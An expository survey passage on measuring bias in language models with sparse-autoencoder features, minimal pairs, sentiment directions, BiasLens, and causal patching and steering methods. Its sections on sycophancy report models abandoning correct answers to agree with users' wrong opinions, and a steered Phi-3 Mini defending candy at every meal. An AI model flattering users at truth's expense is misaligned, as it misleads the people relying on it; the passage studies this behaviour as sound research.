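If ΔP was positive, they measured how consistently the feature ranked prompts with the label above the others, using average precision, a score for which 1 is perfect. Each feature's highest-scoring category became its primary category, and a second could count as secondary if its score was high enough.

Of the 523 features that passed the filter across the eight layers, 121 had "female" as their primary category and 74 had "male". The six features with the highest scores were all male, and the highest scored 0.74 with no secondary category. Female features were linked to nearly every other major category, while male features had fewer links. Mahran and Simbeck conclude that the model represents men as a more separate category and women as a hub. They speculate that this is because the novels take a female viewpoint and often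 describe men from the outside.

The contrast looks weaker in their own totals. Average precision was almost the same for male features (0.31) and female ones (0.30). Six of the 74 male features and 10 of the 121 female ones had no secondary category, about 8 percent in each case. The difference in purity therefore comes from a handful of top features. The Dutch study found something close to the reverse, with information about men spread over many of the vector's numbers and information about women concentrated in a few. The two studies measured different things, but together they give little reason to expect the same pattern in every model.

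When the training text is known, researchers can compare a model's features with it, which isn't possible with most commercial models. For example, features for marriage had strong links to wealth and society but only weak ones to love. Mahran and Simbeck could compare this pattern with the novels and with literary scholarship about them. The model was trained only on the novels, so the pattern can't have come from other training text.

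But the pattern could have come from the prompts. A feature that responds to "wife" will score on both "female" and "marriage" because the researchers gave "His wife" both labels. The study also didn't establish which aspect of the novels produced the pattern. To test the explanation about viewpoint, one could train the same model on novels by men from the same period, or swap the genders in the existing novels, and see whether the pattern changed. Mahran and Simbeck did neither, and they didn't alter any features to see what the model would write.

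An analysis without an SAE might also have found the same themes in the novels. In *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026), a language model that could search a database of another model's vectors and the passages they came from identified the main themes of a text better than an SAE-based method did.

### Other languages and other pronouns

The Gemma experiment also included prompts in German, French and Spanish, but its write-up advises readers to ignore the results. The German prompt, "Die Person war ein junger", led to male nouns 81 percent of the time and never to female ones. But "ein junger" is masculine, so continuing with "Frau" (woman) would be ungrammatical. The French prompt also favoured male nouns, while the Spanish one favoured female nouns. Grammar may have influenced these results too, so they don't establish that the default varies by language. French uses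 masculine nouns such as "directeur" for people in general, and the Spanish prompt began with "persona", which is feminine whatever the person's gender.

Nouns for objects can be used to study grammar separately, since Spanish "luna" (moon) is feminine without referring to a woman. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) used about 6,000 such nouns in Spanish and 6,000 in French to estimate a grammatical gender direction in BERT-type models. They then removed this direction from pairs of job titles such as "actor" and "actriz", and report that most of the difference within the pairs remained. However, the paper defines the remaining difference inconsistently, and one definition measures it along the removed direction, where it would always be zero.

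Grammar can affect whom a model depicts, even if the two kinds of gender are separable inside the model. *Beyond Content* (2025) tested image generators and found that prompts with masculine words produced male figures more often than gender-neutral English prompts, by an average of 51 percentage points. The effect of feminine words averaged only 3 points.

Researchers have studied "he" and "she" more than other pronouns. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies still treat gender as binary. The gender direction is also binary, with a female end and a male end. Someone who goes by "they" may score near the middle, but so may a person whose gender the text hasn't mentioned, or an object such as a table.

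Minimal pairs with "they" are also harder to write, even when the verb stays the same, because "they" can be plural. In "The nurse said they needed a rest", "they" could refer to the nurse's patients. Pronouns such as "ze" and "fae" avoid the plural reading but are rare, so they raise the same problems of frequency and token count as uncommon names. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) covers only "he", "she" and "they", all single tokens. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in longer texts, also leaves out the rarer pronouns, partly because models already had high rates of misgendering people who use "they".

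## What have pairs differing in sentiment or claimed authority shown?

When two sentences differ only in gender, researchers can often say in advance that the model's answer shouldn't change. But a model has to treat "wonderful" and "awful" differently to make sense of a review. A test for bias therefore has to check whether the model attaches sentiment unequally to different groups or topics, which takes at least four sentences, one positive and one negative for each of two groups or topics.

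### Crossing sentiment with a group

Suppose the name Ebony, which Americans tend to associate with Black women, stands for group A, and Amanda, which they tend to associate with White women, stands for group B:

| | Positive (+) | Negative (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | "The conversation with Ebony was wonderful" | "The conversation with Ebony was horrible" |
| Group B | "The conversation with Amanda was wonderful" | "The conversation with Amanda was horrible" |

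Let A+ be the number that the model produces for the positive sentence about group A, and name the other three numbers in the same way. The number could be a sentiment score, a feature's activation or a vector's position along some direction. The quantity to compute is:

(A+ − A−) − (B+ − B−)

Each bracket is the effect of changing the adjective for one name, so the result is zero if the effect is the same for both names. As in the WinoBias formula, anything a name adds to both of its sentences cancels out, which helps with rare names.

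The cancellation can also hide a bias. Here are two invented systems that score sentiment from 0 to 1:

| | A+ | A− | B+ | B− | Crossed difference | Average gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| System 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

System 1 scores every sentence about group A 0.05 lower, which the crossed difference does not measure. System 2 has the same average score for both groups, but its score changes less with the adjective when the sentence is about group A. A study should therefore report both the average difference between groups and the crossed difference.

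The crossed difference also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds of "positive" raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but one of 95 percent only to 98 percent. Adding the same amount to the log-odds for both sentences can therefore produce a crossed difference in probabilities when there is none in log-odds.

SAE features have a similar problem because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Suppose a feature for praise has values of 4 and −4 before ReLU for group A, and 5 and −3 for group B, so the adjective changes it by 8 for both groups. After ReLU the values are 4 and 0 for group A, and 5 and 0 for group B, which gives a crossed difference of −1 instead of 0. A direction in the residual stream avoids this because positions along it can be negative.

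The best-known sentences of this form are in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) introduced in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. Its 8,640 sentences come from eleven templates. Seven templates combine a person with an emotion word, as in "My daughter feels devastated", and four are neutral, as in "I saw Ebony in the market". The sentences refer to people by 40 first names, half African American and half European American, and by ten pairs of phrases such as "my son" and "my daughter".

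Kiritchenko and Mohammad used the corpus to test 219 entries in a 2018 competition on detecting emotion in tweets. The teams ran their systems on the sentences without knowing the sentences' purpose. Of the 36 systems that scored sentiment, 29 gave significantly more positive scores to sentences with European American names, 4 did the reverse, and 3 showed no significant difference. Of the 46 that scored sadness, 35 rated sentences with African American names as sadder. Most of these differences were small. Among systems with a significant gender difference, the average gap was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although changing one word could move a score by up to 0.34.

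These figures are average gaps. Because the corpus crosses people with emotions, Kiritchenko and Mohammad could also have computed the crossed difference, but they compared only sentences with the same emotion word. This choice matters for a system that just adds up a fixed weight for each word, because its crossed difference would always be zero, however prejudiced its weights for names were.

### A direction for sentiment

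To compute either quantity inside a language model, researchers need an internal measure of sentiment. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is an obvious candidate, because it captures more than whether individual words are good or bad. They took 27 examples with a negation, such as "Don't doubt it", and compared the negated word's position along the direction at layers 1 and 10. The word switched between positive and negative in 78 to 100 percent of the examples, depending on how they had found the direction. Someone who measured sentiment at layer 1 might therefore count "never fail" as negative.

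The direction also affects output. When the researchers removed it from a Pythia model, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real film reviews.

A single direction still leaves out much of the difference between a positive text and a negative one. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. They ran the resulting 3,536 texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The average difference between positive and negative texts pointed almost the same way for new events as for those used to find the direction, with median cosine similarities of 0.953 to 0.975. For a single pair, though, the direction typically accounted for only 17 to 30 percent of the squared length of the difference.

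Part of the remainder depended on tone and audience. Du and colleagues could tell from the remainder alone whether a pair was formal or casual, or meant for children or specialists, more often than with shuffled labels. Much of the rest may have little to do with sentiment, because the two versions in a pair can describe different events in different words. In one pair, for example, a restaurant tells everyone about a new reservation time in the first version, while in the second it tells them badly and people have to wait.

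The effect of tone can confound a study of bias. If the sentences about one group are more casual than those about the other, a crossed difference could reflect style rather than the group. "My mom" should therefore be paired with "my dad", as in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, and not with "my father".

*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap inside four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a classifier to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones and used its direction as a scale of pleasantness. On a separate list of words, positions on this scale correlated with human ratings at 0.75 to 0.87. The researchers then wrote descriptions with twelve attributes each, such as "A white … person" and "A black … person", and measured the position of the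 final word, "person", on the scale. For each attribute, they divided the difference between the two average positions by the standard deviation.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a fair model would represent "person" as equally pleasant in every description. This makes sense for race, but the twelve attributes also include intelligence and literacy. Calling someone unintelligent is an insult in ordinary English, so a model that represents an unintelligent person as less pleasant has only learned what the word means. When the researchers asked the models to check their understanding for stereotypes, the overall spread in pleasantness fell by 73 to 88 percent, depending on the model, but for some attributes the gap between the two groups grew.

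### BiasLens

BiasLens dispenses with test sentences about groups altogether. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) present it in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* as a way to measure whether a target concept, such as "food", is closer to one reference concept than to another, such as "positive" and "negative". It works in three steps:

1. For each concept, GPT-4o writes sentences that contain it. At every layer, a simple classifier learns to separate the model's vectors for these sentences from its vectors for random web text. The direction that the classifier uses is the concept vector for that layer.
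2. The model reads a neutral prompt, such as "This is a description of the person", once normally and once with the concept vector added at every layer until the classifiers are 99.9 percent sure that the concept is present. An SAE encodes the final layer's vector from both runs. Each list of activations is scaled to a standard size, and the difference between the two lists, C, represents the concept.
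3. The bias score compares how closely the target's C matches each reference's C:

score = |cos(C_target, C_ref1) − cos(C_target, C_ref2)|

Encoding both vectors before subtracting avoids putting a difference vector through the SAE, but the result still reflects more than the chosen concept. After the researchers pushed Gemma 2 2B towards "food", only 14.7 percent of the active features had labels related to food.

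To validate the score, Gao and colleagues compared it with four behavioural measures of bias. These came from sentiment classification of Yelp and IMDB reviews on six topics, including food and service. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Behavioural measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in F1 (accuracy) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
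| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The abstract reports strong agreement, with correlations above 0.85, but only five of the twelve correlations exceed 0.85 in absolute value, and one of those is negative. Six topics are also very few for a rank correlation, which in this case equals 1 − Σd²/35, where d is the difference between a topic's two ranks. A value of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours, and −0.94 means that one ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the other. The paper is also inconsistent about equal opportunity, for which its text gives 0.43 and 0.60 on the two Gemma models.

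The best agreement was with the difference in F1, but even this is hard to interpret, because it compares how accurately the model classifies reviews that mention a topic and reviews that don't. A model could be less accurate on food reviews without leaning towards positive or negative sentiment about food.

Gao and colleagues also applied BiasLens to medical concepts in Gemma 2 2B. For "pain", the score was 0.117 for male versus female and 0.0008 for white versus black. For "surgery", it was 0.113 for public versus private insurance, which they take as a sign that the model links insured patients with surgery. The score can't support that reading, because both groups are insured and the score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which group is closer to "surgery". It is also unclear whether 0.1 is a large score. Scores for a placebo contrast, such as Tuesday versus Thursday, would help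 show whether it is.

The cause of an asymmetry is uncertain as well. If GPT-4o tends to write "he" in its sentences about doctors, the vector for "doctor" will contain some maleness that came from GPT-4o and may be poor evidence about the model under test. BiasLens steers the model to build its vectors, but it never alters the asymmetry to test whether the model's answers change. A model might place "surgery" closer to private insurance and still recommend the same treatment to everyone.

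### When is it reasonable to defer?

Some difference is also appropriate when sentences differ in claimed authority, as with "I think the answer is B" and "As a professor of physics, I think the answer is B". A physicist's opinion on a physics question is better evidence than a stranger's. Researchers who study such prompts, though, are usually interested in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth.

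Bayes' rule shows how much better. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives option A a probability of p_A and option B a probability of p_B. A speaker who is right with probability q, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, chooses B. The odds of B against A should then be:

(p_B / p_A) × 3q / (1 − q)

Say the model starts with 70 percent on A and 10 percent on B. If a professor is right 90 percent of the time, the second factor is 27, and the odds become 27 to 7 in favour of B, so the model should switch. If a beginner is right 40 percent of the time, the factor is only 2, and the model should stay with A. It should also stay with A against the professor if it starts with 97 percent on A and 1 percent on B. (The formula assumes that the speaker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.)

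A model that abandons a correct answer has therefore not necessarily deferred too much, since the switch may have been sensible if it was only 40 percent sure. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving towards a user's belief by more than the evidence justifies, but notes that in conversation the quantities in Bayes' rule are usually unknown. *BASIL* (2025) tries to estimate them. It asks models for probabilities before and after adding evidence to the prompt, then compares the change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes. It has no true probabilities for the evidence, so its standard depends partly on the models' own estimates.

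A model shows undue deference most clearly when it answers correctly and confidently with no opinion in the prompt, then gives up that answer because someone asserts a different one without support. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) focuses on these switches from correct to incorrect answers. The evidence is stronger if the model gives way to a beginner as readily as to a professor. Tests should also include speakers who are right, because otherwise a model that ignores everyone would get the best possible score.

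### Do claims of expertise change answers?

The speakers in *When Truth Is Overridden* were always wrong. *When Truth Is Overridden* gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, along with a user's incorrect opinion. With no mention of expertise, the models chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time on average. The study then varied the speaker's stated expertise, in the first person ("I believe") and the third ("they believe"). The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer that the speaker had suggested:

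| Model | Beginner, "I" | Expert, "I" | Beginner, "they" | Expert, "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51% | 58% | 46% | 48% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65% | 64% | 43% | 43% |
| Falcon 7B | 91% | 88% | 77% | 71% |

The study's conclusion that expertise hardly matters is roughly true of the first-person prompts, although expertise raised Pythia's rate by 7 points, more than the reported maximum of 4.4. It isn't true of the third-person prompts, where expertise raised the rate by 9 to 11 points in Qwen, Llama and OLMoE and lowered it by 6 points in Falcon.

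One possible explanation is that models discount what users claim about themselves. The subtitle of *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) similarly calls deference to a source and agreement with a user "not interchangeable". Another possibility is that agreement with "I believe" was already so common that a claimed title could add little, but this wouldn't explain why Qwen and Llama, whose agreement rates could have risen much further, agreed slightly less with experts.

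*When Truth Is Overridden* attributes the sycophancy it found to the user's opinion, not the user's claimed authority. Llama followed self-described beginners 49 percent of the time and self-described experts 46 percent, whereas a model that weighed testimony sensibly would follow experts more. It is harder to say how much of this deference was undue, because the rates include questions that the models would have got wrong without seeing any opinion.

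Later work found a stronger effect of expertise. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), misleading endorsements from highly credible people significantly lowered accuracy, even in models that reason step by step before answering. This result conflicts with the main finding of the 2025 study but fits its third-person results for Qwen, Llama and OLMoE.

### Do models represent a speaker's expertise?

*When Truth Is Overridden* also claims that expertise has no effect because the models don't encode it. As evidence, it compares vectors from Qwen and from the last of Llama's 32 layers, reduced to a few dimensions by principal component analysis. In Llama, the average vectors for beginners and experts had a cosine similarity of 0.903, and those for intermediates and experts 0.997. Vectors for prompts with an opinion but no stated expertise pointed almost the opposite way, with similarities between −0.955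 and −0.998.

This is weak evidence that the information is missing. The analysis keeps only the directions of greatest variation, which were probably determined by the opinion-only prompts because they lack an introductory phrase. It may therefore have discarded any difference between beginners and experts. Even a similarity of 0.903 corresponds to an angle of about 25 degrees. The last layer is also a poor place to look, since its vectors mainly serve to predict the next token. If a title hardly changes the answer, it should hardly change those vectors, even if the model represented it clearly ten layers earlier.

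Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a representation of expertise in the middle layers of language models. They computed a difference-in-means vector for expertise from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They gave Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B work-related questions, followed by the user's occupation. For nearly all of the 20 occupations tested, the model's activation vector lay further along the expertise direction when the user's job was relevant to the question.

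Adding the direction generally made the models' answers more complex, and subtracting it made all three models less likely to recommend hiring a job applicant. Neither task involved a wrong opinion, so the results show that the models represented expertise but not whether they deferred to it. *Who Endorsed It?* comes closer to testing deference. It found that subtracting an expertise vector removed the effect of misleading endorsements, while adding the vector made models trust less credible people more.

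As with sentiment, prompts can combine a claim of expertise with a demographic group to test whether the claim has the same effect for every group. Fuentes and Mueller used prompts such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer". Naming a relevant occupation usually reduced the differences between demographic groups along the expertise direction in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but often increased them in Gemma 2 9B.

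A similar design can separate a feature for deference from one that merely responds to the word "professor". It needs four prompts: the question alone, the question with a title, the question with an opinion, and the question with both. For each feature, one computes:

(title and opinion − opinion alone) − (title alone − question alone)

A feature that responds specifically to a professor's opinion gets a nonzero score, while one that responds equally to "professor" whether or not there is an opinion scores zero.

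### What is inside a sycophancy vector?

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* also describes an attempt to start from a behaviour, sycophancy, and find the corresponding features in Phi-3 Mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers took multiple-choice answers that did and didn't flatter the user's views, and used the difference between the model's vectors at layer 20 as a sycophancy vector. They then searched the SAE's dictionary for three features whose weighted sum came close to that vector. They didn't use the SAE's encoder because it is unreliable for difference vectors.

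None of the three features was clearly about flattery. Feature 15036 was most active on answers, some of them incorrect. Feature 45142 seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and feature 40352 seemed to respond to multiple-choice questions after the answer had appeared. The vector came from multiple-choice answers, so it may have captured their format along with any sycophancy.

Feature 45142 also carried some information about whether an answer was correct. The researchers showed Phi-3 Mini MMLU questions with each of the four options filled in as the answer, and checked which one activated the feature most. They report an accuracy of 56.1 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the model itself. It's unclear how far above chance this is, because the summary and the detailed account define accuracy differently. In the summary, it is the share of questions where the feature was most active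 on the correct option, for which guessing would give 25 percent. In the detailed account, it is the accuracy at judging answers correct or incorrect, for which guessing would give 50 percent. Three other features did equally well, and the result didn't hold up on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Steering with the three features was less effective than steering with the original vector. Phi-3 Mini normally answered no when asked whether everyone should eat candy for every meal. Adding the original vector at a strength of 100 made it answer yes and defend the idea in slightly garbled English, and at 120 its answers became incoherent. With the three-feature version at 100, its answer began "Yes, I agree" but then explained that candy for every meal was a bad idea. In Gemma and Gemma 2, the researchers found no small set of features that reproduced the effect of the sycophancy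 vector.

Sycophancy may not have a single internal representation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on facts with agreement on opinions. Their representations were more unified in Gemma 3 12B and more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, so a feature that tracks one kind of agreement in Llama may miss the other.

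## How can one test whether a feature changes the answer?

Many studies of gender and sentiment compare a model's internal vectors without altering them. Such a comparison can find a feature that differs in every pair but has no influence on the answer. The feature may respond to the changed word without any later layer using it to answer the question. For example, a model might use a feature for "she" to choose between "himself" and "herself" but not to estimate a salary.

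A feature can also differ between the two sentences without affecting the answer. The name "Maria" might activate one feature for women and another for Spanish names. Both would differ in every pair that replaces "Maria" with "Daniel", so no statistic from those pairs could show which one led the model to write "nurse". Researchers can only find out by changing one feature, leaving the other alone and checking whether the answer changes.

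### One equation for ablation, patching and steering

An SAE writes the model's vector as h = W_d a + b_d + error. If a researcher changes the activation of feature i from a_i to a new value a′ and leaves everything else alone, including the error, only one term of the sum changes:

h′ = h + (a′ − a_i) d_i

Here d_i is the feature's direction, column i of W_d. The model then runs its remaining layers on h′ instead of h. Ablation sets a′ to zero or to the feature's average over many texts, activation patching uses the value from the partner sentence, and steering uses a value the researcher chooses. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 in the "she" sentence and 1 in the "he" sentence. In the "she" sentence, ablating it to zero subtracts 4d_i from the vector, patching it subtracts 3d_i, and steering it to 20 adds 16d_i.

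For minimal pairs, patching is usually the most relevant of the three. If a feature is equally active in both sentences, patching it has no effect, while ablating it may change the answer a lot. A feature for hospitals could behave this way in a pair about a nurse. Both answers would depend on it, but it couldn't be the reason they differ.

Replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction after changing the feature also deletes the error, and that alone might change the answer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps the error and treats it as one more part of the model, which can be patched like a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the reconstruction in both runs, so that they differ only in the feature. This comparison is fair, but it describes a model that is missing part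 of h.

### How much of the effect goes through one feature?

Measuring an effect requires an output measure, m. For a question about jobs, m could be the model's score for "doctor" as the next token minus its score for "nurse". This difference is the logarithm of the odds of "doctor" against "nurse". Two quantities follow from it:

total effect = m(partner) − m(original)

effect through feature i = m(original, with feature i at its value in the partner) − m(original)

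This example uses an invented pair, "Maria works at the hospital. Maria is a" and "Daniel works at the hospital. Daniel is a". Maria's sentence is the original. The last column gives the probability of "doctor" if the model could output only one of the two words.

| Run | m | Change | "Doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | −0.30 | | 43% |
| Daniel | 0.90 | 1.20 | 71% |
| Maria, with Daniel's value for the feature that changed most | −0.25 | 0.05 | 44% |
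| Maria, with Daniel's value for the feature that ranked fourteenth | 0.40 | 0.70 | 60% |

The feature that changed most accounts for 4 percent of the total effect (0.05/1.20), and the one ranked fourteenth accounts for 58 percent. If the first changed by 9 and the fourteenth by 1.4, then each unit of change in the fourteenth affected the answer about 90 times as much. Someone who listed only the ten features with the largest differences would have included the first and missed the fourteenth. The remaining 0.45 could come from other features, from the error, or from features that have an effect only in combination.

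This result still needs a control. If the fourteenth feature tracks gender, replacing its value in the sentence about Maria with its value from a sentence about Anna should barely change Maria's score.

A researcher can also hold the fourteenth feature fixed and let everything else change, by running Daniel's sentence with Maria's value for that feature. The change in m from Maria's original sentence is the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through the feature. If the effects are additive, the direct effect will be 0.50.

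### Ranking thousands of features

Patching every feature separately is expensive, so researchers usually estimate the effects from the slope of m:

effect through feature i ≈ (a_i in the partner − a_i in the original) × ∂m/∂a_i

The slope, ∂m/∂a_i, is how fast the output measure changes as the feature's activation changes. In the invented pair, the fourteenth feature would need a slope of 0.5 to give 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation developers use in training, gives the slopes for all the features at once. This method is called attribution patching. For 50 pairs, it takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while testing each feature separately would take about 2.5 million runs.

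The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same between the two values. *SAGE* (2024) notes that the estimate can fail when the slope is zero at the starting point. Suppose a feature has no effect on m until its activation passes 2, after which each unit adds 1 to m. If its activation is 0 in the original sentence and 5 in the partner, patching it raises m by 3, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 0 is zero.

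The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the feature's two values. With ten points from 0.5 to 5, the slope is 1 at six of them and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is 5 × 0.6 = 3. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients.

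Even a rough slope tends to be a better guide than activation to a feature's effect on the answer. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) cites a footnote in the Claude 3 Sonnet study by Templeton and colleagues, which reports that the effect of zeroing a feature correlated much more strongly with its attribution score than with its activation. Most labels, however, describe what activates a feature.

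Researchers also use slopes to predict how changing one feature affects the features of the next layer. This is harder with SAEs that keep only the k largest activations. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token, for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. In 84 percent of cases, zeroing one feature in the earlier layer changed which features the later SAE kept.

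The standard prediction assumes that the same 16 features stay selected, and its median error in predicting the features was 0.739 times the size of the true change. Li's version selects the top 16 again after adding the predicted changes, which reduced the median error to 0.121. However, it was worse at predicting how the model's choice of verb would change. A feature that enters the top 16 jumps from zero to near the cut-off, and together these jumps are larger than the change in the model's own vector.

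*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning, advises shortlisting features with high attribution scores and then checking each one by patching or ablation.

### Where the method comes from

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, separates the routes by which a treatment has its effect. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to gender bias in GPT-2 models. In place of the aspirin, it studied neurons and attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer.

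In one study, researchers gave a language model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". The ratio for this prompt was 3.1%/22.4%, or 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", it rose to 31.5%/2.4%, or 13.1. They defined the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which is 92.6 here. To find the effect through a single neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had with "man". They combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. To test attention heads, they used sentences from WinoBias and Winogender and mostly swapped "she" and "he".

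A small part of the network produced most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on WinoBias sentences as patching all of them, and patching 4 percent of the neurons had as much effect on the profession prompts as patching every neuron. The total effect on those prompts was 112 in the trained model but only 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the effect came from training.

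Not all of this effect was bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 after "nurse" but could still have a ratio of 13.1 after "man", because "he" is the normal pronoun for a man. Its total effect would be 12.1. Some of the influential neurons may therefore only represent the meaning of "man". The pronoun swaps in WinoBias are a closer test of stereotypes because both versions mention the same two occupations.

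Marks and colleagues later used the same kind of measure with SAE features. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They concede that the comparison is unfair, since one error term can hold far more information than one neuron. When they removed the error terms from the residual stream, the model's performance dropped sharply.

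### Too much strength

A badly chosen steering strength can produce almost any result. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs, using prompts such as "My favorite drink is". At a strength of 5, a feature for the health effects of coffee changed the answer from a margarita to coffee. At 6 the answer was "a simple cup of hot tea", and at 8 the grammar began to break down.

Turning up a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. When asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin at every reported strength of a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics".

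Ronge and colleagues present these as warning examples, not as a survey of typical features. They also show only one randomly sampled continuation for each strength, so soccer could have appeared before tennis by chance. The probability of "tennis" might have risen steadily and overtaken that of the other sports only at strength 2. Recording that probability at each strength would show whether this happened, and a steady rise would be better evidence than a single striking answer.

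Papers also define steering strength differently. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, multiply it by the largest activation in the prompt, while *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* adds a vector of fixed length. In a Qwen model, a vector of length 1,000 was 63 percent as long as the average vector in the prompt but 119 percent as long as the average vector in the response. The same setting was therefore almost twice as strong, relative to the average vector, once the model began to answer.

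Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that features needed very different steering strengths to produce the same effect. How close a feature's direction was to its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicted the strength it needed, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3 8B, this measure predicted whether a feature could be steered at all, but not how much strength the responsive features needed. A study that tests all features at one strength may therefore miss the effects of some and push others too far.

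### Unnatural states and backup pathways

Patching avoids extreme values because it uses a value from a real sentence. It can still create a combination of values that never occurs, since one feature's value now comes from Daniel's sentence and all the others come from Maria's.

Patching one feature can change the answer through a route that changing the name does not activate, which researchers call a dormant pathway. Suppose a model's vector has only two numbers. The first changes with the name, but no later layer uses it. The second strongly affects the answer but is the same for every name. A feature whose direction includes both numbers will differ between the two sentences, but in a normal run other features or the error cancel its effect on the second number. Patching the feature alone leaves that effect uncancelled, so the second number moves and the answer changes. One check is to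 patch all the features and the error together and see whether the answer still changes.

Backup pathways cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a model writes "nurse" if either of two features is active, and both are active for Maria. Ablating only one doesn't change the answer, so each seems irrelevant, but ablating both does. Patching either feature into Daniel's sentence would also reveal its influence, so it is useful to test pairs in both directions.

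Real models do have parallel routes. Marks and colleagues found two in Pythia-70M for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". One group of features detects that the subject is singular and directly favours singular verbs. Another group carries the same information to the end of the clause. Feature splitting may create further copies. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features at a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B and could not tell them apart by testing words that matched their labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests that adding such related features to the best-scoring ones can improve steering.

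When Vig and colleagues patched each neuron in GPT-2 small separately, the effects summed to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap may be arithmetic, because their measure is a ratio, and changes to a ratio multiply even if the neurons don't interact. For example, if each of 100 neurons raises the ratio by 5 percent, the separate effects add up to 5, while the joint effect is 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held for other measures too, so arithmetic may not explain the whole gap. For attention heads, the separate effects summed to within about 11 percent of the joint effect.

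### Damage to unrelated abilities

An intervention can shrink a bias score by making the model worse in general. If it halves the differences between all of the model's scores, the gap between Maria and Daniel falls from 1.2 to 0.6, but the gap between Paris and Rome as the capital of France also halves.

The damage can also be narrow and hard to predict from a feature's label. One feature that Ronge and colleagues tested, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". When they strongly suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A test that used only prompts about drinks would have missed this effect.

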